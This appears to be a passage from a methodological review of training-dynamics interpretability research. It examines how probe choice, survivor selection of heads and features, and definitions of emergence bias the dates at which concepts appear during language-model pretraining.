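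Representations seem to be steadier late in pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) applied probes from earlier checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B to later ones. A probe from step 200,000 still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the last checkpoint, but the AUC of another probe design fell from 0.67 to 0.56. These probes also predict how well the model will perform, not whether it encodes a concept.

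Evidence from post-training is mixed. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base models and their post-trained versions. Within the text itself, the average loss in d′ across models was at most 0.15. Here d′ is equivalent to d/s and measures separation in units of noise. Starting from d/s = 4, that loss would lower accuracy only from 97.7% to 97.3%.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found a median AUC loss of 0.037 after LoRA, a common lightweight fine-tuning method. The loss depended heavily on the concept, so a single correction factor for frozen probes would not work. Across all the updates Duan tested, including weight compression, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUC, compared with 8% of probes for refusal.

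Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared a frozen and a refitted probe on the same checkpoints of a model learning to code by reinforcement learning. The probes read which items in the prompt went together. The frozen probe, trained on the base model, fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the refitted one fell to 0.792, so about half of the frozen probe's loss remained after refitting. They caution that this does not cleanly divide the loss into rotation and missing information, and they found no trend in the refitted score in a second measurement.

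Frozen probes therefore look least reliable in early pretraining, which is where many emergence dates fall.

### What a refitted probe can learn by itself

Refitting removes the final model from the measurement, but a new probe can learn part of the task from its own training examples. A linear probe that reads 2,048 numbers can generally fit any labels for up to 2,049 examples. Testing on new sentences catches this memorising only if they don't repeat the old words. An untrained network already gives each word a fixed random vector, so a probe can learn that "table" is usually a noun and label it correctly in the test.

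This effect is large in *Subspace Chronicles*. At step 0, before any training, probes for parts of speech and for words that refer to the same thing both scored above 60% on F1, an accuracy measure that accounts for missed cases and false alarms. A 60% threshold for emergence would therefore count both as already present at step 0.

The simplest remedy is to score the same probe on the untrained network at step 0 and date the improvement over this baseline. *Subspace Chronicles* also compared codelengths, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the network's activity. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, which increase if the probe succeeds by memorising many words. Dividing each codelength by the one at step 0 measures what training has added. By this measure, information about parts of speech continued to become easier to extract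 after the F1 score had levelled off.

Researchers can use control tasks to check for the same problem at every checkpoint. In a common version, they give each word a random label, such as "A" for every "table" and "B" for every "run", and use the same labels in training and testing. These labels are unrelated to the model's training, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 90% on parts of speech and 85% on the random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points.

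Selectivity is useful for judging a probe, but it can mislead as a measure of emergence. If the real score stays at 90% while the control score falls from 70% to 50%, selectivity doubles from 20 to 40 points. This could happen just because individual words became harder to identify, even if the model's representation of the concept did not change. Studies should therefore report both scores.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) used different controls when they probed finished models for concepts such as ambition and envy. They trained some probes on randomised text or randomised labels and tested them on the original examples. This can expose a leak between training and test data, but it is a weak test of memorising, because a probe trained on random labels should score near chance on the true ones however much it can memorise. Their other check is more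 convincing. They compressed the activity until the probes had fewer than 80 weights, and accuracy was still good. A probe that small has little room to memorise thousands of training examples.

None of these controls can show that the representation at step 2,000 later became the final one. A study has to compare checkpoints with each other to show that.

### What an alignment map can create

An aligned probe seems to offer the best of both methods, since it allows for rotation but keeps the final model's definition of the concept. The trouble is that a flexible map can do the probe's work. Write h for the old activity, w for the final probe's direction, and A and c for the map. The aligned probe's output is

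w · (Ah + c) = (Aᵀw) · h + w · c

The right-hand side is another linear probe on the old activity, with direction Aᵀw. If the analyst fits the map by ordinary least squares, this is the same probe they would get by refitting on the old activity with linear regression, using the final probe's outputs on the final model's activity as labels.

An aligned probe can make a representation appear continuous when it was not. Suppose an early checkpoint records only which words are present, while the final model represents whether an act is wrong. The alignment map can learn to turn activity for "betrayed" into activity for wrongdoing. The probe then detects wrongdoing at the early checkpoint, although the model there did not represent it. In Reblitz-Richardson's easy sentence pairs, words alone were enough for 86% accuracy. An untrained network also gives each word a distinct vector, so a flexible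 map might let the probe detect moral content even at step 0.

Bernas and colleagues ran the component tests on seven models. One test used a learned map to rebuild the final model's activity from an earlier checkpoint's components. In every test, they put the selected components back into the model and measured the effect on its predictions. The table gives medians across the seven models. An error of 1 means that the rebuilt activity was no closer to the real activity than the average of the real activity would be.

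| What the selection had to preserve | Components kept | Accuracy lost (points) | Error in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity itself | 73.0% | 0.37 | 0.215 |
| Predictions read by the output layer through a fitted map | 83.4% | 0.47 | 0.270 |
| The model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.80 | 0.959 |
| The final model's activity, from an earlier checkpoint | 28.6% | 2.68 | 1.006 |

A loss as small as 2.68 points does not by itself show that early checkpoints already held most of what the final model uses. It is hard to compare with the 0.80-point loss in the test of preserving a model's own predictions, because that test stays within one checkpoint. Bernas and colleagues list transfer separately for this reason, and they warn that successful transfer can reflect the flexibility of the map as well as continuity.

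Their detailed results suggest that this warning matters. The median error of 1.006 means that the translated activity was typically no more accurate than the average activity, but the final model still predicted well, probably because the rest of the network was intact. For Pythia 410M, one decomposition method kept 0.0% of the components after rounding, so the final model received almost the same vector for every input. Its predictions still changed slightly less than they did with another method that kept 20.8%.

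The age of the source checkpoint also made little difference. Using the last checkpoint before the final model as the source, instead of the earliest, reduced the disturbance to predictions by about 4%. When the source was the final checkpoint, which needed no translation, two of the four decomposition methods did worse in most models than they had from the earliest source. These scores seem to depend more on how well the map was fitted than on when the concepts formed.

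Allowing only rotations limits the problem. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it cannot amplify a faint signal, and for activity with 2,048 numbers it has about 2.1 million adjustable values instead of 4.2 million. But this restriction may be too strict. Dingeto found that rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, although that figure comes from two pairs of separately trained models and one pair of checkpoints from the same run.

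Even a successful rotation is weak evidence of continuity. McCann fitted rotations between Pythia models trained from different random starts, and explained variance inside the network reached 0.85 to 0.99, higher than the 0.73 between two checkpoints of a single run. These models share no training history, so the rotation can only show that they encode similar information. Likewise, an aligned probe that works at step 2,000 shows that the information was present then, but not that the final representation developed from it.

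However, separately trained models can serve as a baseline. In *Subspace Chronicles*, the angles between probes from neighbouring checkpoints are 45 degrees, well below the 80 degrees or more between probes from models with different random starts. This is better evidence that a representation persisted from one checkpoint to the next, because the researchers compared the probes directly, without fitting a map between them.

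## Tracking only the heads and features that survive

Probing studies examine a whole layer's activity, regardless of which components produced it. Other studies follow individual components, such as attention heads or the features of a sparse autoencoder. They often find the important components in the final model and trace them back through the checkpoints. This is survivor selection, because the study includes only components that are still present at the end of training. It misses any component that performed the same function earlier and then disappeared.

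### What a backward trace leaves out

Suppose heads A and B perform a task early in training, but B later stops and C takes its place. The early model has a complete mechanism, but an analyst who traces only the final model's heads, A and C, back through training never examines B. The analyst sees that A was active early and C was not, and may conclude that only half of the mechanism had formed.

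Three measures describe how an early set of components E compares with the final set F:

recall = components in both sets / components in F

precision = components in both sets / components in E

Jaccard overlap = components in both sets / components in either set

In the example, E is {A, B} and F is {A, C}, so recall is 1/2, precision is 1/2 and the Jaccard overlap is 1/3. A backward trace can measure recall because it follows every component in F, but it can't measure precision or Jaccard overlap, which also depend on components like B that are in E but not in F.

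Like choosing a layer based on the final model, tracking only the survivors also tends to make emergence dates late, because the best survivor can never score higher than the best component overall.

In the extreme case, no part of an early circuit survives to the end of training. Kendiukhov describes experiments on synthetic data in which transformers first solved a task using examples in the prompt. With more training, they stored the solution in their weights and lost the earlier circuit. Tracing the final circuit back through training would not reveal that the model had ever solved the task another way.

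### Turnover among induction heads

Xu gives the clearest measurement of what a backward trace misses. The study covers Pythia 1B, which has 128 attention heads, and OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which have 256 each.

Xu looked for induction heads using a screen from a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026). The screen uses 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which tokens A and B appear together once and A appears again at the end. A head passes if, at the second A, its attention to B is at least 50 times what it would be if spread evenly. Xu applied this test to every head at eight to ten checkpoints per model.

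Two thirds of the final heads pass this screen very early in training, yet the early and final circuits overlap by only about a third. The early circuit here is the set of heads that pass at the first checkpoint where any head does. Xu's figures imply these head counts:

| Model | Early heads | Final heads | In both | Recall | Precision | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
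| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Pythia and OLMo have the same Jaccard overlap for different reasons. In Pythia, three of the five early heads dropped out and one new head joined. In OLMo, the one early head stayed and two others joined it. A backward trace would therefore miss most of Pythia's early circuit but none of OLMo's. This difference is the most relevant fact, and precision measures it directly, but a study that reports only the Jaccard overlap leaves it out.

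Comparing only the first and last circuits can also miss heads that appear and then disappear between them. At least three OLMo heads passed the screen at 23 billion tokens, but one of the three heads in the final circuit passed only at the end of training, so at least one of the earlier heads was not in the final circuit. That head may have been a borderline case, since Xu reports no clear example of an induction head decaying in OLMo.

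Some of the heads that dropped out had been very strong. The two strongest induction heads at OLMoE's first checkpoint gave the correct token 165 and 156 times the baseline attention. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 3 and 1, while another OLMoE head had risen from 25 to 165. The effect remains when the threshold is changed, with the overlap staying between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100.

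Attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text, behave differently. From when sinks first appeared to the end of training, their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no head stopped being a sink. Tracing the final sinks backwards would therefore miss none in these runs. Whether survivor selection distorts a history depends on the kind of component, and an analyst can find out only by screening the early checkpoints.

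The one-third overlap between Xu's early and final circuits is still much more than two separate runs would share by chance. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), three small models trained with different random seeds had 12 induction heads between them, and no two models had one in the same position. But Xu had only one training run per model, and different heads would probably drop out in another run.

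### Whether the lost heads still mattered

A head can lose the attention pattern that defines an induction head and still help the model do induction. Xu tested this by disabling components (ablation) and measuring how often the model's top prediction was correct on the random sequences.

Disabling Pythia's three early dropouts lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed. At the end of training, disabling the same heads changed accuracy by only +0.3 points, no more than disabling random heads from the same layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that ablating a head in the final model shows only whether the model depends on it at that checkpoint. Ablating heads in the final Pythia model would therefore not have revealed that these three once mattered.

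In OLMoE, disabling the dropouts lowered performance by 10.3 points early on and still lowered it by 4.0 at the end. Xu attributes the difference to what each head became. Pythia's three dropouts all turned into attention sinks. One OLMoE dropout did too, and disabling it at the end lowered performance by only 0.3 points. But OLMoE's two strongest early heads became duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its previous occurrence. Finding the earlier A is one step in working out that B comes next, so these heads may now perform a different step in the same mechanism. Disabling one of them at the end lowered performance by 3.1 points.

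Another OLMoE head supports this explanation. It was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never showed the induction pattern, but disabling it lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. The screen therefore misses part of the mechanism even in the final model, and some of the turnover it finds is heads changing roles.

These final effects are less certain than the early ones. The final models predicted the right token only about 4 to 5% of the time on the random sequences, so a loss of 3 or 4 points is most of their accuracy. One set of random heads can also move the score by several points, and Xu compared each result with four to eight such sets. Only OLMoE had heads that turned into duplicate-token heads, so it is unclear how common this is.

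### Turnover in other tasks

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found turnover using causal tests throughout. They studied how Pythia 1B chooses "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They measured how much the model's preference for the correct verb weakened when they replaced a head's output with its average. They also swapped in the head's output from a matching sentence about one key and measured how far the preference moved towards "is". A head's score is the smaller of the two effects, as a percentage of the maximum.

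| Step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5 | 48.4 | under 2 |
| 2,000 | 49.4 | 30.7 | under 4 |
| 5,000 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

These figures show that tracking only a surviving head can date emergence much too late. An analyst who starts from the final model would pick head 7 in layer 13, which emerges at step 18,000 with a threshold of 40%. Screening every head at each checkpoint gives step 1,000, because both heads in layer 15 already pass. The model was choosing the right verb 99% of the time by step 2,000, so the later date is a poor estimate of when it learned agreement.

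Yao and colleagues also found turnover in all ten training runs of Pythia 410M that they examined: the set of the three most important heads changed between steps 2,000 and 143,000 in every run, and the most important head changed in six. Turnover is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one run.

The neurons that process the subject noun developed differently. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by importance and counted how many they needed to account for half of the effect. In Pythia 1B, the count fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 83 at step 5,000, and 70 of those 83 were among the original 555. Measured against the step-5,000 set, the earlier set has 84% recall but only 13% precision. Tracing the surviving neurons back would give a reasonable date for the mechanism, but the analyst would miss most of the neurons the early model used.

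Heads can change while a model's overall method stays the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits afresh at each Pythia checkpoint. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Pythia 160M, one head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the sequence of steps by which the model found the name stayed stable.

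This is good evidence that a description of the algorithm can stay accurate for longer during training than a list of heads. But Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the final model and tested for it only at checkpoints where all its parts were present. Their test could miss a different method the model used before those parts had all formed.

### Features chosen because they last

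Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, studied sparse autoencoder features in Pythia 160M and 410M. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of four layers at each of seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). To follow features from one checkpoint to the next, they measured how strongly each feature responded to each of 20,000 tokens. They then matched features one to one, accepting only pairs whose responses had a correlation of at least 0.5.

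Stecher and colleagues call a feature a persistent carrier if it is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model has 51 carriers and the larger has 49. By step 1,000, 73% of the carriers in the smaller model and 59% in the larger were present. They conclude that these features are largely settled in the first 1% of training.

The rule for choosing carriers favours this conclusion. A feature that first appears at step 40,000 can be present at four checkpoints, but one that first appears at step 80,000 can be present at only three, which is too few to qualify as a carrier. The rule therefore excludes every feature that first appears after step 40,000, in the last 72% of training, however much the final model depends on it.

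If equal numbers of new features appeared at each of the six checkpoints and all of them lasted, one sixth (17%) would be present by step 1,000. The rule would keep only the first three groups, which would raise the share to 33%. The rule therefore exaggerates the early concentration, but it doesn't create it by itself, because the real figures of 73% and 59% are well above 33%.

Stecher and colleagues tried stricter rules for the smaller model and took the results as further support:

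| Checkpoints required | Carriers | Present by step 1,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 6 | 51 | 37 | 73% |
| At least 5 of 6 | 43 | 37 | 86% |
| All 6 | 37 | 37 | 100% |

Every row has 37 early carriers. The stricter rules remove only features that appeared later, so the rising share of early carriers is not evidence of an early start. The share reaches 100% by definition, since a feature present at all six checkpoints must be present at step 1,000.

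The rule also excludes some features that mattered early. In layer 17 of the larger model, Stecher and colleagues found features at step 1,000 whose removal disturbed the model's activity, but none lasted long enough to become carriers. In the last layer of the smaller model, the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's predictions continued to improve. That layer has no carriers. Its earlier features are missing from the history of carriers because of this drop, which happened more than halfway through training.

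### What the carriers do

Ablation shows that the carriers matter as a group. Removing all of them from the final checkpoint raised prediction error by 0.90 nats in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger. (A nat is a unit of log probability. A rise of 0.90 means the model gives the correct next token about 40% of its former probability, as a geometric average.) For comparison, Stecher and colleagues removed a similar number of shorter-lived features, which were in the same layers and responded to similarly broad ranges of text. This raised the error by 0.57 nats in the smaller model and 0.14 in the larger.

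The difference is clear in the larger model, but in the smaller one the uncertainty ranges overlap (0.51 to 1.26 for carriers, 0.27 to 0.90 for other features), so features outside the carrier group may matter nearly as much.

Nearly all of the carriers' effect in the smaller model comes from 19 features that are hard to interpret, many of which respond to fragments of characters or encoding errors. Removing those 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with a very wide range (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which respond to things like word endings and sentence openings, raised it by 0.001. The ablation is therefore weak evidence about when the model formed the concepts it relies on.

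Stecher and colleagues also tried to predict at step 1,000 which features would become carriers, using six measures of how each feature fires. The AUC was 0.80 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. But carriers are rare, so only 4 of the 37 features ranked highest in the smaller model were future carriers, which is still about nine times the rate expected from guessing.

This is a fair result as a forecast of which features will last, but it does not show that the predicted features already had a special role at step 1,000, because the labels depend on later checkpoints. A feature that was important early on and then vanished counts as a negative example. Some of the predictor's success may also come from the matching. Features that fire often give more reliable correlations on 20,000 tokens, so they may be easier to pair between separately trained autoencoders. Training two autoencoders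 on the same checkpoint would give a baseline rate of failed matches, since any feature that fails to match there has not disappeared from the model.

Stecher and colleagues also found that the carriers' firing patterns settle before their directions. At step 1,000, carriers already respond to much the same tokens as they do at the end of training. But the direction each one adds to the model's activity starts out almost unrelated to its final direction and keeps changing through most of training. When the researchers gave the carriers in the final model their step-1,000 directions, prediction error rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, at least as much as when they removed the carriers.

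This fits the evidence that frozen probes fail early in training even when the information is present. But the selection of carriers makes the contrast look stronger than it is. Carriers are chosen partly for stable firing patterns, because a feature whose firing pattern changes quickly fails the matching test and counts as one feature ending and another beginning. The rule doesn't exclude features whose directions change quickly. The directions may also have changed together because the layer's whole activity rotated, as McCann found in a smaller Pythia model. The test with old directions can't separate such a rotation from changes in individual features.

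### When tracing backwards is the right method

Tracing backwards is the right way to study how the final mechanism formed. A researcher who wants to know how head 7 in layer 13 came to control verb agreement should follow that head, including through the thousands of steps when it did almost nothing. Heads that dropped out matter only if they affected its development.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) used both kinds of selection to explain why Pythia models temporarily prefer the wrong name early in training on the task with Mary and John. At step 2,000, Pythia 160M chooses the right name only 32% of the time, although its general predictions are improving.

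To find out what was missing, they started from the final model, identified the head that does most to suppress the repeated name, and traced it back through training. At step 2,000, the head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name. At step 3,000, as the model was recovering, it gave 85%, and by the end of training 93%.

They also put only the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model. Accuracy rose from 32% to 69%, and the model's average preference moved 35% of the way to its final value. In the 410-million and one-billion-parameter models, the same experiment closed 68% and 41% of the gap. This is strong evidence that the head's development contributed to the recovery, and getting that evidence depended on choosing the head from the final model.

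The backward trace could not explain why the early model did worse than guessing. A missing suppressor would leave the model without help but would not push it towards the wrong name, so something else had to be doing that. Dahiya and Blondin therefore selected heads again at the early checkpoint and found that 21 of the 144 were making the answer worse. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name, the model's preference shifted towards the right answer. When they changed the name the heads were reading, the heads' output followed the new name, which showed that they were copying it.

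Conversely, selecting components at an early checkpoint misses those that join later. Following Pythia's five early induction heads forward would miss one of its three final ones, and following OLMo's single early head would miss two.

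## How the definition of emergence sets its date

A study needs a rule to turn a concept's curve of scores over training into a date of emergence. Even with the same measure, different rules can give dates tens of thousands of steps apart for the same concept.

### Five common rules

Write t₁, t₂, …, t_N for the checkpoints in order, and S(t) for the score at step t.

| Rule | Emergence date |
|---|---|
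| Fixed threshold | the first checkpoint with S(t) ≥ θ |
| Fraction of the final value | the first checkpoint with S(t) ≥ α × S(t_N) |
| Steepest rise | the middle of the interval with the largest [S(tᵢ₊₁) − S(tᵢ)] / [log tᵢ₊₁ − log tᵢ] |
| First peak | the first tᵢ with a higher score than both of its neighbours |
| Half of the area | the step by which the area under S reaches half of its total for the run |

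Reblitz-Richardson uses a fixed threshold to date the emergence of moral content. The 98% rule of Blevins and colleagues is a version of the second rule that uses the best score instead of the final one.

A single score that is high by chance can trigger a threshold rule. He and colleagues guard against this by requiring the score to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row. Their threshold is 55%, or 5 points above the untrained network's score if that is higher. In the earlier example of picking the best of 24 layers, the chance of a false crossing was 42% at each checkpoint. If errors are independent, the chance of three in a row starting at a given checkpoint is about 7%. However, the study cannot date anything to the last two checkpoints, and it misses representations that last for only one or two.

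He and colleagues applied this rule to 35 categories of words in the output layer of Pythia 160M, and the dates fell between steps 128 and 1,000. They also found that the largest gain between neighbouring checkpoints fell in the same range for 33 of the 35 categories (94%), which makes the dates more convincing than if they came from one rule. If the largest gains were spread evenly over the pairs of checkpoints, about 10% would fall in that range.

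### Dates that change when training continues

Here is an invented curve for a concept that a probe reads at chance (50%) at step 1,000:

| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 50 | 58 | 72 | 78 | 80 | 84 | 90 |

Suppose one analyst has the run only up to step 16,000 and another has all of it. Using log time, they get these dates:

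| Rule | Run ends at 16,000 | Run ends at 64,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First score of at least 70% | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 90% of the final score | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| Steepest rise | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Half of the area above chance | 6,600 | 15,300 |

The score never falls, so it has no first peak. Under the fraction rule, the date moves from step 4,000 to step 32,000 even though the first 16,000 steps are identical. This is endpoint anchoring, even though no layer or probe is chosen. Rescaling a curve to end at 1 and then finding where it passes 0.9 has the same effect.

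The steepest-rise rule compares every interval in the run, though it doesn't use the final score. If the score had jumped from 80% to 100% between steps 16,000 and 32,000, the date would have moved to about step 22,600.

Even a fixed threshold can depend on the endpoint if researchers choose the threshold after seeing the results. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) uses a score of 80% on a two-option grammar test, partly because the models reach it within the checkpoints studied. This is a sensible way to date every model, but a shorter run might have led to a lower threshold and earlier dates.

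The endpoint can also decide whether a capability gets a date at all. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) counts a capability only if the model's top prediction is correct at the last checkpoint. It then places the date midway between the first correct checkpoint and the one before. The researchers checked that the models did not go back to wrong answers, so the rule probably has little effect on their results. In a study where models lost capabilities more often, the rule would leave out any that a model gained but lost by the last checkpoint.

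*What do Language Models Learn and When?* measured how much the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold matters. The study ranked tasks by when each model learned them and compared the rankings between pairs of models:

| Rule | Mean rank correlation, 36 pairs of models |
|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.860 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.790 |
| 50% of the model's best score | 0.528 |
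| 80% of the model's best score | 0.500 |

The finding that models learn tasks in a consistent order therefore depends heavily on fixed thresholds. The researchers attribute this to weak models, which can reach half of their own best score without being able to do the task. A model whose best score is 10%, for example, "learns" the task at 5%.

That is probably right, but the treatment of unsolved tasks may also contribute. Under a fixed threshold, all the tasks a model never learns tie for last place. If two models fail the same hard tasks, those tasks rank last for both, which raises the correlation but gives no information about the order of learning. Under a relative threshold, any task on which the model scores above zero gets a date, so these ties mostly disappear.

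### Linear time and log time

The steepest-rise and half-area rules also depend on how a study measures time. Consider a score that closes the same fraction of its remaining gap at every step:

S(t) = 1 − exp(−t/T)

Nothing special happens at any point on this curve. Its slope in linear time is

dS/dt = (1/T) × exp(−t/T)

which is largest at t = 0 and falls from then on. In log time, the slope is the gain per unit of ln t:

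dS/d(ln t) = t × dS/dt = (t/T) × exp(−t/T)

On a log axis, the slope of the score starts at zero, peaks at t = T, where the score has reached 63% of its limit, and then falls. With T = 10,000, dating the concept by the steepest point gives step 0 on a linear axis and step 10,000 on a log axis. The curve is S-shaped on the log axis, so it can look as if something happened around step 10,000.

Biophysicists deliberately use this property. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution, a histogram with logarithmic bins peaks at the time constant T. *Single-channel kinetics of BK (Slo1) channels* uses such a plot to show how long an ion channel typically stays closed, and *Allosteric activation of vinculin by talin* uses one to separate two timescales in the unbinding of a protein. The log-time peak of a training curve is likewise a reasonable estimate of how long learning takes, but it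 is not evidence of an event at that step.

In the invented table of scores, switching from log to linear time moves the steepest rise from step 2,800 to step 1,500, because the score rose 8 points between steps 1,000 and 2,000 but only 7 points per 1,000 steps over the next interval. The half-area date for the full run moves later, from step 15,300 to about step 36,400, because the later intervals are much wider in linear time.

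A threshold crossing doesn't have this problem. The exponential curve reaches 0.5 at step 6,931 on either axis. Any axis that always increases during training leaves threshold crossings at the same checkpoints and keeps events within a run in the same order. The total distance the weights have travelled is such an axis, but their distance from where they started isn't, because it can shrink if they move back.

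*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) checked a sudden change in a language model against both of these axes and the overall size of the weights. The change was abrupt on all three, so it is unlikely that longer optimiser steps alone explain it.

Durations and lags are less stable than the order of events, because which of two lags is longer can depend on whether time is measured in steps or on a log scale. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* measures the lag in steps between a model passing 80% on the examples that stand in for its training data and passing 80% on new grammar examples. If one model passed these thresholds at steps 1,000 and 3,000, and another at steps 10,000 and 14,000, the second would have the longer lag in steps (4,000 against 2,000) but the shorter one in log time (0.5 doublings against 1.6).

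Comparisons between training runs need even more care, because each run may convert steps into tokens at a different rate. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with different batch sizes, the number of text sequences used in each step. They fitted straight segments to each model's induction score and took the first bend as the date, so their dates mark the start of the rise. With B for the batch size, C for the length of each sequence and K for a constant, they found

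steps to emergence = K / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

tokens to emergence = K × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the batch size therefore makes induction heads form after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. The formula for tokens fits well (the correlation between predicted and observed values is 0.986), so a few noisy dates are unlikely to explain these opposite effects. A comparison between runs has to state whether it measures time in steps or tokens.

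### Concept Energy under three rules

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of rule can affect a paper's main finding. The study examines whether training acts on a concept before a probe can read it well. It covers twelve concepts in Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B at 19 checkpoints: the powers of two from step 1 to step 512, then roughly every doubling up to step 128,000, and step 143,000.

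Five of the concepts concern the frequency of words and short word sequences. Four concern grammar, such as parts of speech, and three concern meaning, such as whether a name belongs to a person or a place. For each concept, Wang and colleagues measured Concept Energy in four stages.

1. They fit a new linear probe at every layer of every checkpoint. The directions the probe uses form the concept's subspace, which has k of the d dimensions of the model's activity.
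2. They compute the gradient of the model's prediction error with respect to that activity. The gradient points in the direction in which a small change would raise the error most.
3. They find the share of the gradients' total squared length that lies in the concept's subspace, and compare it with the share k/d expected for a random subspace.
4. They do the same for a control task with random labels and subtract the result.

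In symbols,

engagement = log₂ [share / (k/d)]

Concept Energy = engagement for the concept − engagement for the control

For parts of speech in Pythia 410M, k is 15 and d is 1,024, so a random subspace would capture about 1.5% of the total. If the concept's subspace captured 5.9% and the control's 2.9%, their engagements would be 2 and 1, and the Concept Energy would be 1. A positive value means the model's predictions are especially sensitive to the concept's directions, but Wang and colleagues point out that it does not show that the model uses the concept.

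For decodability, they subtracted the control probe's score from the real probe's and dated emergence to the steepest rise in the difference, measured in log time. For energy, they used the first peak large enough to pass a test. They dated each layer separately and averaged the dates, giving more weight to layers with higher energy. Two events counted as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart.

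By these rules, energy came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia 410M and 9 in Pythia 1B. Wang and colleagues then tried two other definitions of the energy date. The table gives the number of concepts for which energy came earlier than decodability, at the same time, and later:

| Energy date | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| First qualifying peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest value in the run | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
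| Half of the positive area, in log time | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The half-area rule almost removes the pattern. For some concepts, the choice of rule changes the dates enormously. In the median layer of Pythia 1B, the energy date for word frequency is about a fifth of the decodability date if one uses the first peak, but about 180 times the decodability date if one uses the highest value.

Wang and colleagues prefer the first peak because their hypothesis is about the first time that training engages with a concept. That is a fair reason, but the choice makes the comparison with decodability uneven. About 45% of the energy curves have more than one peak, and the study dates these by the earliest, whereas it dates decodability by its largest rise, whenever that occurs. If energy and decodability both changed twice, at the same two moments, with the larger change second, the study would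 find that energy came first. Comparing the first energy peak with the first substantial rise in decodability would be a better test.

This difficulty does not arise for parts of speech, since every layer in both models has exactly one energy peak. The peak coincided with the rise in decodability in the smaller model and came slightly later than the rise in the larger one.

The half-area rule has the opposite bias. Energy often stays positive long after its first peak, and that later area makes the date later. The 4/5/3 result is therefore weak evidence that engagement with these concepts starts late, but it does show that much of the engagement continues after the concept becomes readable.

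The first-peak rule also depends on the endpoint, though less obviously. Before testing a peak, Wang and colleagues rescale the energy curve by its lowest and highest values over the whole run. A peak normally has to rise above the valleys on both sides by at least 25% of this range, although a smaller drop on one side is enough if the rise on the other is at least 75%. An early peak of 0.3 between two valleys at 0 passes if the highest value is 1.0. If training continued and energy later reached 1.5, the same peak would be only 20% of the range and would no longer count.

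Changing the measurements mattered much less than changing the rule for dating emergence. Using the probes' raw scores instead of subtracting the controls gave counts of 10/2/0 and 10/1/1. Leaving the activity uncentred in Pythia 410M did not change the counts. For parts of speech, the energy and decodability dates still coincided when they came from separate halves of the data. Concept Energy therefore looks fairly reliable, and the uncertainty lies mainly in how its date is defined.

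The evidence that energy precedes behaviour is somewhat better. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia 410M, the dates were step 297 for decodability, 357 for energy and 1,414 for behaviour, measured as accuracy on a grammar test. The decodability and behaviour dates both mark the steepest rise, so at least the gap between those two does not come from different definitions of emergence.

### Averaging over layers and seeds

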